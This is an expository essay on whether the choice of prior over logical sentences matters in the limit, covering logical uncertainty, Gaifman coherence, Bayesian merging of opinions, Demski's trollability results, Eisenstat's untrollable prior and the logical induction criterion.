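# Does the choice of priors over logical sentences matter in the limit? What logical induction shows

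## What is a prior over logical sentences, and why ask whether it matters?

A prior over logical sentences is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before working out which of them follow from its axioms. The idea belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which draws on probability theory, mathematical logic and computer science. Mathematicians hold opinions about conjectures long before anyone proves them, and they change those opinions on evidence that falls short of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the temptation to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, although his theorem does not settle the conjecture. Standard probability theory provides no way to determine how much more trust the bound justifies.

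### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what follows

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but cannot predict its output. The output might depend on an input that was set by a coin toss nobody saw. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the person has not done the calculation. They could settle the question about the digit by thinking alone, but they would have to look at the coin to learn how it fell. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical.

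Probability theory in its usual form leaves no room for logical uncertainty. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then:

1. Whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A.
2. The axioms of arithmetic prove φ, and a provable sentence follows from any sentence whatever, so "1+1=2" implies φ.
3. So φ is at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1.

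If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. Either way, a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability is already certain about the digit, although a sensible estimate for someone who has not calculated it is about one in ten. The assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs is usually called logical omniscience.

I. J. Good recognized the difficulty in 1950. It also undermines the Dutch book argument, the best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability. According to this argument, a reasoner who breaks the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. But the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can arrange such bets just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Taken at full strength, the argument implies that anyone who does not know every mathematical truth is irrational.

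An obvious fix is to waive line 1 until someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967, as did Paul Christiano in 2014. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, waiving the constraint doesn't settle which probabilities a reasoner should have before the proof is found, so a prior has to supply them.

### Theories, decidable sentences and coherence

Here, a theory Γ is a set of axioms from which the reasoner's theorems follow. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. PA's language can express claims about what any computer program will output, so a reasoner with opinions about arithmetical sentences also has opinions about what programs will output.

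A sentence is decidable if the theory proves or refutes it, and independent otherwise. The sentence about the digit of π is decidable, as is any claim about the output of a program that eventually halts, even if running the program would take longer than the age of the universe. Kurt Gödel showed that PA has independent sentences, and that adding axioms cannot remove them all as long as the axioms stay consistent and a computer can list them. One independent sentence of PA is the arithmetical statement that PA is consistent.

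What would it take for probabilities to respect a theory completely? Haim Gaifman gave the answer that the field still uses in 1964. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets these conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- if Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

A completion of the theory is a list of all the sentences of the language, each marked true or false so that the marks never contradict one another or the axioms. A coherent assignment amounts to a lottery over completions, and P(φ) is the chance that φ is marked true on the list drawn. Theorems are true on every list, so they have probability 1. An independent sentence is true on some lists and false on others.

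If Γ neither proves nor disproves φ, coherence allows φ to have any probability q between 0 and 1. Suppose we pick at random between two completions, one in which φ is true and one in which it is false, and pick the first with probability q. The resulting probabilities are coherent and give φ probability q. Coherence does constrain such sentences jointly. If Γ proves "φ or ψ" without proving either, then probabilities of 0.2 for φ and 0.3 for ψ are incoherent, because at least one of the two is true in every completion and so their probabilities must add up to at least 1. Any probabilities that satisfy all such constraints are coherent. When Γ does decide a sentence, coherence fixes its probability at 1 if Γ proves it and 0 if Γ disproves it.

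However, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no computable function is coherent over arithmetic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and its probabilities add up correctly. A coherent function may also give probability 1 to non-theorems, so this doesn't follow directly from the fact that no program can tell theorems from non-theorems. The proof is by contradiction. If a program could calculate coherent probabilities to any accuracy, it could go through the sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of all the choices so far above zero. At least one option always works, and the program could find it by calculating more decimals for both until a nonzero digit appeared. Together, the choices would form a computable completion of PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

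The essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that one must use either a distribution that nobody can compute or one that is inconsistent. A reasoner that runs on an actual machine is inconsistent at any given moment, but it can improve over time. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent distributions that a program can approach in the limit, using an old method for building a completion. The method starts from the theorems of PA and goes down a list of all sentences, adding each sentence unless those already accepted refute it, in which case it adds the negation. A program can only treat a sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation, but its verdict on any particular sentence eventually stops changing. Mixing several completions built this way gives probabilities other than 0 and 1.

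The starting point can have a permanent effect in this recipe. If the list begins with the sentence that PA is consistent, the finished completion contains that sentence, and the same holds for its negation. Two programs that follow the recipe with differently ordered lists can therefore run forever, make no mistake about any theorem, and still give opposite answers on whether PA is consistent.

### Where the question came from

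Interest in such priors grew out of several literatures. Since the 1950s, philosophers of induction, including Hilary Putnam, had wanted to define degrees of confirmation for a language rich enough to express science. Later work, such as *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) by Marcus Hutter and co-authors, addressed what probability to give a sentence when all one has is the probabilities of other sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, did the most to make the search for a good logical prior a research problem in its own right.

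Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes some results by Christiano, Hahn and others from a workshop that MIRI held on the subject in December 2013. Hahn imagines a mathematician with a finite memory, who assigns probabilities only to a limited set S of sentences. He calls these probabilities coherent if they add up properly and if two sentences get the same probability whenever a proof of their equivalence fits entirely inside S. This condition is much weaker than Gaifman's. A mathematician who meets it can be unsure of a theorem if no proof of it fits inside S. The function that assigns the probabilities is the prior, and the mathematician updates it by Bayes' rule when adopting new axioms. Many functions qualify, and a main aim of the workshop was to find "the best possible prior", or failing that, some properties that a good one should have.

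A year later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed "Logical Priors" among the open technical problems in MIRI's research programme, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked which priors over logical sentences are satisfactory and can be approximated by a reasoner with limited computing power. They argued that because PA does not settle every sentence, a reasoner that works with PA needs some distribution over the ways of completing it. The reasoner could not use such a distribution directly, but it could start with a rough approximation and refine it over time. They thought that refining the approximation was the whole problem of logical uncertainty in miniature. They found none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory, partly because nobody yet knew which properties a logical prior should have or which it could have.

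This research had a practical but distant aim. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with how anyone could have justified confidence in the reasoning of a machine more intelligent than people. A machine that considers the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, is working out what follows from things it already knows, and it will rarely have time to finish. Yet the standard tools for studying good reasoning, including game theory and Bayesian networks, assume that the reasoner is logically omniscient. In January 2015 Soares and Fallenstein published a report on the topic, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, whose abstract states that no satisfactory theory yet existed. MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), presents it as the third of six reports setting out the institute's agenda.

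These two uses of "prior" differ slightly. For Hahn, a prior is a state of belief that the reasoner has and then updates. For Soares and Fallenstein, it is closer to an ideal distribution that the reasoner approximates better and better. In both cases somebody has to choose the prior, because neither logic nor the axioms determine it. So it is convenient to use the word broadly, for the probabilities a reasoner gives to sentences before it has worked out whether they are provable, or for whatever in its design fixes those probabilities. The broad sense is needed for logical inductors, the reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, because they are defined by a test that their beliefs must pass over time and not by any particular starting beliefs.

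Whether the choice of prior matters in the limit determines how much was at stake in the search for the best one. If all reasonable priors eventually lead to the same beliefs, a bad prior only delays the reasoner in reaching them. If they don't, two reasoners with the same axioms and unlimited time to think could disagree forever without either making an error in logic, and anyone who builds such a reasoner decides some of its final opinions by choosing its prior, knowingly or not.

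### Three ways for a prior to matter

Suppose two reasoners share a theory but start from different priors, and on day n they give a sentence φ probabilities P<sub>n</sub>(φ) and Q<sub>n</sub>(φ). The question "Does the prior matter in the limit?" can then mean several things, which may have different answers.

**Do both reasoners end with the same probability for each fixed sentence?** This question fixes φ and lets n grow. If both reasoners become coherent in the limit, they agree on every decidable sentence, because coherence requires probability 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. Any lasting disagreement must therefore concern independent sentences. Even a simple method gets the decidable sentences right in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and switch a sentence to 1 on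 finding a proof of it. In the limit, that reasoner gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, but it is not coherent, because it leaves an independent sentence and its negation both at 0.

**Do they agree on each new sentence as it comes up?** Here the sentence changes each day, and we ask whether the gap between P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) and Q<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) shrinks to zero. Suppose φ<sub>n</sub> is the claim that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Every φ<sub>n</sub> is true, but proving it takes 1 day for the first input, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third and so on. One reasoner gives every unproved sentence probability 0.3, the other gives it 0.8, and both move to 1 when a proof appears. They eventually agree about every sentence in the sequence, but from the second day onward they are always 0.5 apart on the newest one. So eventual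 agreement on each sentence doesn't rule out permanent disagreement on the current one, which is usually the one a reasoner needs an opinion on.

**How long does agreement take?** A theorem about limits can be true without indicating when its conclusion starts to hold. Mercier and colleagues raise this problem with their own construction. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they generally know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. A program that approaches a coherent distribution over arithmetic gives no such assurance at any stage, so Mercier and colleagues consider distributions of this kind, including their priors, useless to finite beings. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on the speed of convergence.

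## When do priors wash out under Bayesian updating, and does this carry over to logic?

A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior and, on learning E, replaces the probability of every claim A with its conditional probability, P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E). Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, reasoners who update this way on the same data end up agreeing, even if their priors were very different. These theorems are the main reason to expect priors to "wash out", but a reasoner who learns from proofs may not meet their conditions.

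### A small prior allows only a few mistakes

The simplest result concerns a hypothesis H that entails every observation in a sequence E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, .... For example, H might be "this machine prints only 1s", and E<sub>n</sub> the observation that the nth symbol is a 1. Let w > 0 be the prior probability of H.

1. Before each observation, the reasoner gives it a probability conditional on the earlier ones. By the definition of conditional probability, the first n of these predictive probabilities multiply to P(E<sub>1</sub> and … and E<sub>n</sub>).
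2. H entails all n observations, so this product is at least w, however large n is.
3. No factor is above 1. If k of the factors are 1/2 or less, the product is therefore at most (1/2)<sup>k</sup>.
4. So (1/2)<sup>k</sup> is at least w, which means that k is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/w).

If the prior w is 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, the reasoner gives probability 1/2 or less to at most 20 of the infinitely many observations. By the same calculation, at most 131 get probability 0.9 or less. The predictive probabilities must approach 1. In *What Logics of Induction are There?*, the philosopher John Norton finds it astonishing that any prior above 0, however small, is enough for this.

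The prior matters here only through its logarithm. A reasoner who gives H one chance in a trillion, about 2<sup>−40</sup>, can make up to 40 bad predictions instead of 20. But the theorem limits only how many bad predictions the reasoner makes, not when, so the last may come very late.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which dates from the 1960s, uses this result by giving some weight to every sequence that a program can print. It is defined using a universal computer U, which can imitate any other computer. The prior M<sub>U</sub>(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x when coin tosses supply its program. If a program of k bits prints an infinite sequence, the tosses produce that program with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>, so the sequence has a prior of at least 2<sup>−k</sup>. A reasoner with this prior therefore gives probability 1/2 or less to at most k of the sequence's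 actual bits. A program can approximate M<sub>U</sub> from below, but none can calculate it exactly.

The definition depends on the choice of U, called the reference machine. Let V be another universal computer, and suppose U can run V's programs after reading an interpreter c bits long. The tosses produce this interpreter with probability 2<sup>−c</sup>, and after that U behaves like V. So M<sub>U</sub>(x) is at least 2<sup>−c</sup> times M<sub>V</sub>(x) for every string x. Similarly, if V can run U's programs after reading an interpreter d bits long, M<sub>V</sub>(x) is at least 2<sup>−d</sup> times M<sub>U</sub>(x). Changing the machine therefore changes the prior by at most a constant factor and adds at most a constant number of mistakes.

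However, that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone who wants to favour a particular hypothesis can design a machine on which its program is one bit long. The guarantee also covers only passive observers, since an agent whose actions affect what it sees may never see the data that would correct its beliefs.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which also covers hypotheses about chance. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two reasoners, with priors P and Q, who watch the same endless stream of data. If Q gives probability 0 to every event that P does, then, with probability 1 according to Q, their opinions about the whole future merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. If P and Q give probability 0 to exactly the same events, both reasoners are certain in advance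 that they will come to agree.

The condition is stricter than it looks because it applies to events that involve infinitely many observations. Suppose one reasoner is sure that a coin lands heads with chance 0.5 and another is sure that the chance is 0.6. Both give positive probability to every finite run of tosses. But the first is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.5, and the second gives that event probability 0. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss will always differ by 0.1. If both had spread their belief over all possible biases, their opinions would have merged.

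Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a version for reasoners who assign a probability to every sentence of a first-order language, one with "for all" and "there is". The language contains arithmetic and some empirical predicates, such as "the nth toss lands heads". A possible world, in their sense, settles which numbers the empirical predicates apply to. The reasoners test a list of sentences in turn and condition on the results.

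The theorem requires the tested sentences to separate the worlds: for any two different worlds, some sentence on the list must be true in one and false in the other. Given such evidence, it has two parts, both of which hold with probability 1:

- The probability of every sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.
- If two priors are equally dogmatic, the largest gap between them on any sentence tends to 0.

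For priors that a formula of arithmetic can define, "equally dogmatic" means giving probability 0 to the same sentences. For other priors, the condition is somewhat stronger. The second part ensures agreement even on a sentence that changes each day, such as a prediction of the next toss, although the probabilities may never converge. Gaifman and Snir also allow the reasoner to choose each test based on earlier results. If the evidence distinguishes worlds only when they differ on some class of sentences, the conclusions still hold for that class.

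They note that without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long "the long run" is. They also note that "probability 1" means probability 1 according to the prior itself, so the theorem gives what they call an "inner justification" of learning from experience but doesn't justify any particular prior.

### Can a reasoner be too sure of reaching the truth?

Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) turns this inner certainty into an objection ("orgulity" means pride). Belot imagines a reasoner who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and must judge, for example, whether it is eventually constant. Any finite run of bits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded on this question if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. One such prior puts half its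 weight on fair coin tossing and spreads the other half over all the eventually constant sequences, giving each a positive share.

Someone who chooses the bits can keep an open-minded reasoner wavering forever. They show 0s until the reasoner thinks "yes" is more likely than "no", switch to a continuation that makes "yes" less likely than "no", and then return to 0s. Open-mindedness guarantees that a suitable continuation always exists. Belot proves that the sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense. The exceptions form a countable union of sets, each so thin that any finite run of data can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. Yet the reasoner assigns probability 0 to the whole collection of sequences that keep it wavering. Belot argues that Bayesians must therefore be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

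Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, describes several replies. Brian Skyrms argued in 1984 that it makes no sense for a reasoner to ask why the real sequence should lie outside a set of probability 0, because the probabilities are that reasoner's own beliefs. In 2015, Simon Huttegger proposed ignoring distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw, and Brian Weatherson proposed replacing exact probabilities with imprecise ones. Adam Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that the objection does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them holds. Without this rule, a reasoner can rationally doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

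Giving up countable additivity also weakens the theorems, and researchers are still working out what remains of them. Nielsen (2021) published a theorem that was meant to show that two conditions pick out exactly the priors with a strong form of convergence, which does not require countable additivity. In this form, the errors shrink on a common schedule for all sequences outside a set of arbitrarily small probability. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, refuted the theorem by constructing a prior that meets both conditions and converges to the truth with probability 1, but not in this strong sense.

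Zaffora Blando keeps standard probability theory and asks which questions give rise to Belot's problem. For several classes of question that are close to what finite data can settle, convergence is typical in Belot's sense too, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, take a similar approach to merging. They ask on which individual sequences the next-bit predictions of computable priors come together. They characterize two standard definitions of a random sequence, due to Per Martin-Löf and Claus-Peter Schnorr, by a form of merging in which the gaps between the predictions have a finite sum. Vovk (2008), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, had already recast merging results as betting games, with explicit strategies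 and conclusions that hold for each sequence.

### Why proofs are unlike other data

Suppose now that the data are theorems of PA and the reasoner's prior over arithmetical sentences is coherent. Every theorem φ already has probability 1, so P(ψ | φ) equals P(ψ) for every sentence ψ, and seeing a proof of φ changes none of the reasoner's probabilities. If two coherent reasoners assign probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 to the sentence that PA is consistent, they will still do so after reading every proof in PA. Running programs doesn't change these probabilities either, because PA can prove the output of any program that halts.

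The two reasoners may be equally dogmatic, but the separation condition fails. Every theorem of PA is true in every completion of PA, so no list of theorems can distinguish a completion in which PA is consistent from one in which it is not. Gaifman and Snir's theorem avoids this difficulty because the same arithmetical sentences are true in all their worlds. Their reasoners therefore assign probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence before the first test, even if PA cannot prove it. They use the tests to learn about other things, such as coins.

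A reasoner with a computable prior does have something to learn from proofs, since such a prior cannot be coherent. Suppose a program calculates P exactly, P obeys the laws of probability with respect to Boolean logic ("and", "or", "not"), and P gives no theorem probability 0. Then some theorem has probability 1/2 or less. Otherwise every theorem would have probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence below 1/2. A program could then output "yes" for sentences with probability above 1/2 and "no" for all others. It would always halt, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, and logicians have shown that no such program exists.

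The same argument applies after the reasoner has learned that first theorem, t<sub>1</sub>. There must be a second theorem t<sub>2</sub> for which P(t<sub>2</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>) is 1/2 or less, then a third, and so on. The prior probability that the first n of these are all true is at most (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, so the reasoner gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true together. This means w would be 0 in the limit theorem, which then puts no limit on the number of mistakes. The condition of Blackwell and Dubins also fails, because any coherent prior gives probability 1 to the event that this reasoner rules out. Skyrms's reply to Belot doesn't help either, because someone tossing a coin can dismiss awkward sequences as events that will not happen, but a reasoner who reads proofs will see the theorems of PA.

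The universal prior is not computable, so the sorting argument does not apply to it directly. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) suggested numbering the sentences of PA and updating the universal prior on bit N being 1 when someone proves sentence N, or 0 when someone refutes it, in the hope that the prior would pick up every computable regularity among the theorems. Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof, and cousin_it withdrew the claim after finding a simple example in which Bayesian learning misses a pattern.

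In the example, half the prior's weight goes to "all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random", and half to the reverse. The data consist only of 0s. The probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 starts at 1/2 and then alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. Before each even-numbered bit, the reasoner assigns probability 2/3 to a 0, and this never improves. The limit theorem does not apply, because the claim entails only half of the data. Scott Garrabrant replied that this kind of failure arises when the real world has probability 0 in the prior. He argued that logic is too complicated for any one hypothesis to predict in full, so a good method has to learn to trust each hypothesis on the patterns it gets right.

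Wei Dai raised a separate difficulty. A short program could search all proofs up to a length such as 10<sup>100</sup>, print the answers it finds and toss a coin for the rest. Its answers would agree with every proof that anyone is likely to supply, so programs of this type would soon hold almost all the weight, although they would take too much computation for anyone to run.

### How the order of proofs can steer a reasoner

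In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, asked what happens to a reasoner with a computable prior when a "troll" chooses the order in which the reasoner sees proofs. The troll shows only valid proofs, but can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence x as close to 0 or 1 as they like. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes the same assumptions about P as the sorting argument and requires P(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

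1. The troll finds a theorem t for which P(t | x) is 1/2 or less. The sorting argument, applied to probabilities conditional on x, guarantees that there is one.
2. The troll shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. The reasoner conditions on it. If x is false, "x implies t" holds automatically, so the cases in which x is false keep all their weight. If x is true, "x implies t" holds only if t is true too, so the cases in which x is true lose at least half of theirs.
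4. The odds of x against not-x are now at most half of what they were.
5. The new probabilities are still computable and still give no theorem probability 0, so the troll can repeat the trick with another theorem.

If x starts at probability 1/2, it falls to at most 1/3 after one round, 1/5 after two and less than one in a thousand after ten. The troll can raise the probability of x by doing the same to not-x. If the prior gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, the troll can alternate forever between lowering and raising the probability of any independent sentence, so that probability never converges. The troll can also do this to a decidable sentence until it is proved or refuted.

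Demski compares the first step to losing some confidence in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. That seems a reasonable reaction to a surprising consequence. The troll exploits it by choosing consequences that are theorems anyway and therefore have no bearing on x. The reasoner still loses confidence in x because it doesn't yet know that t is a theorem.

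Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner who conditions on the statement that t is provable, and whose probabilities respect a logic of provability called GLS. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later described this as a highly questionable model of a reasoner with limited resources. Garrabrant's version doesn't use this model, so the problem remains. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that a troll with less computing power can succeed through a series of smaller shifts in the odds, so it doesn't need to find proofs that halve them in one go.

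This matters even when nobody is malicious, because a reasoner that searches for proofs on its own also meets them in some order. Demski's main concern is that such a reasoner might troll itself. Two reasoners with the same prior and the same axioms could then hold very different opinions at arbitrarily late times, only because they searched differently. One remedy discussed at MIRI was to account for how the evidence was selected. If someone pulls balls out of a pit, what their colours tell you about the rest depends on whether that person is picking at random. Demski had not found a good way to model this for proofs.

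### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, found a way to do it. Demski, in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, presents the construction:

1. Give every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw sentences at random according to these weights, one after another for ever. Discard any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by Boolean logic alone, and draw again.
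3. Let the prior probability of a sentence be the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting sequence.
4. Treat the sequence as a model of the order in which proofs arrive. When the nth proof establishes φ, condition on "the nth sentence drawn is φ", and not merely on φ.

The first three steps come from an earlier prior of Demski's, and Eisenstat added the fourth. The chance of drawing a given sentence next depends only on the sentences already drawn, so conditioning on the first n sentences is the same as restarting the process with those n as fixed constraints. The reasoner's probability for x is then the chance that x is drawn later.

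This blocks the troll. As long as the earlier sentences do not rule out x by Boolean logic, x has a chance of at least μ(x) of being the next sentence, so its probability cannot fall below μ(x). Likewise, its probability cannot rise above 1 − μ(not-x) while not-x remains possible. The troll can still prove "x implies t" for many theorems t, and after each proof, x is ruled out if not-t comes up first. But the total weight of these not-t sentences is at most 1 − μ(x), however many the troll adds.

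The probabilities also converge. Given an independent sentence x and a small margin of error, Demski picks a finite set of sentences that will never be decided, large enough that the draw will almost certainly reach x or not-x before any undecided sentence outside the set. These sentences have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some day the proofs will have excluded every combination they ever will. Later proofs can then hardly affect the probability of x. The limit depends on which sentences are eventually proved but not on the order of the proofs, and if every theorem of PA is eventually proved, the limit is coherent.

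The protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. For example, at most 99 can have more than 0.01. For all the others, the guaranteed range runs from 0.01 or less to nearly 1, and a troll may be able to move their probabilities across most of that range before they settle. Another commenter calls the method a bit of a cheat. The reasoner always expects the next sentence to be drawn from the same fixed distribution, however one-sided the proofs so far have been, and never learns that somebody is selecting them. Demski still regarded logical induction as the gold standard. It also gives every sentence a limiting probability, but it does not update by Bayes' rule.

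Eisenstat's prior removes the effect of proof order, but the weights μ have a permanent effect. Let x be the sentence that PA is consistent. If one reasoner sets μ(x) to 0.6 and another sets μ(not-x) to 0.6, the first will always give x a probability of at least 0.6 and the second will always give it at most 0.4. No proof in PA settles x, so they will disagree about it forever, even if they read the same proofs in the same order.

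## How does a logical inductor form its beliefs, and where is its prior?

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a reasoner that passes a betting test. If the reasoner had to buy and sell bets at its own probabilities every day, no fast betting program could win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor does not start from a list of weights for sentences, as Eisenstat's prior does. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Reasoners with quite different opinions can pass the test, so to find out where their differences come from, we have to look at the test's requirements and how an actual algorithm meets them.

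### Markets, theorems and traders

A share in a sentence φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1 as its price per share. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, …, one for each day. If P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ probability 0.75 on day n and has to buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents.

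Theorems come from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, …, each of which contains the one before. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Taken together, the sets must be logically equivalent to the theory Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues call any assignment of true or false to all sentences a "world". A world is plausible on day n if it obeys Boolean logic and makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true. Because D<sub>n</sub> is finite, many worlds that contradict Γ are still plausible on day n.

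A logical inductor has only Boolean logic built in. It treats a sentence that begins with "for all" as a single unit with no inner structure, and it has to receive even the rules for using "for all" as theorems. An algorithm for PA would receive messages like "#8517 is false" or "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for one such unit. It has to work out everything else it believes about arithmetic from these messages.

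A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes the prices through day n and returns an order to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences at the current prices. The size of the order must be a continuous function of the prices, so it can't change abruptly when prices change slightly. Strategies may add and multiply prices and rational numbers, take the larger of two quantities, and divide by quantities of at least 1. A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

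Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. In worlds where 1+1=2, the trader gains 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false. In worlds where 1+1≠2, the trader loses as much as $6.47. These worlds remain plausible until the deductive process rules them out.

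### The logical induction criterion

To judge a trader, take its net worth after every day n, in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Formally, let T<sub>i</sub> be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) be the value in world W of everything it holds after day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

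{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Any market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor over that process.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process releases the theorem. Before then, the trader might be down 50 cents for each share it has bought, so it never risks more than t/2 dollars. From day t onwards, "1+1=2" is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars after n days, and its gains grow without limit.

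If the market instead kept the price at 50 cents for a thousand days and then raised it permanently to 1 dollar, the same trader would make at most 500 dollars. This does not count as exploitation, because the criterion allows any finite loss. The criterion therefore avoids Eells's objection to the Dutch book argument, since a bookmaker can make only a limited amount from a single logical fact if the market eventually prices it correctly.

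The outcome is different for an independent sentence, such as "PA is consistent". If the market always prices it at 50 cents and a trader buys a share every day, the trader might be n/2 dollars ahead or n/2 dollars behind after n days, since worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible. Because its possible losses have no bound, the trader does not exploit the market. A trader can still profit from independent sentences if their prices are incoherent together. In section 1's example, φ and ψ have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, although the theory proves "φ or ψ". Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", they are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the purchase for as long as the prices last.

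Traders can be much narrower than the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. One trader might only compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, whatever φ means. Another might bet only on even-numbered bits. If a market got stuck like the Bayesian reasoner in cousin_it's example, this second trader would exploit it by paying 67 cents for a share in each even-numbered 0 and collecting a dollar every time.

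The polynomial-time limit on traders is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call it "not crucial to the definition". For example, allowing only traders that need at most about n<sup>2</sup> steps would give a weaker test, which a faster but less capable reasoner could pass.

### Why traders must respond continuously

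The prices must keep traders from profiting, but what the traders do depends on the prices. If their strategies could change abruptly as prices change, there might be no such prices. For example, a trader could buy one share of φ when its price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This trader gains in some world whatever the price, because when it buys, it gains more than 50 cents in the worlds where φ is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents in the worlds where φ is false.

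Such a trader would always win if φ referred to the market itself. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it; otherwise, it is false and the trader has sold it. With one such sentence for each day, the trader would exploit every possible market if it waited for each bet to settle before making the next.

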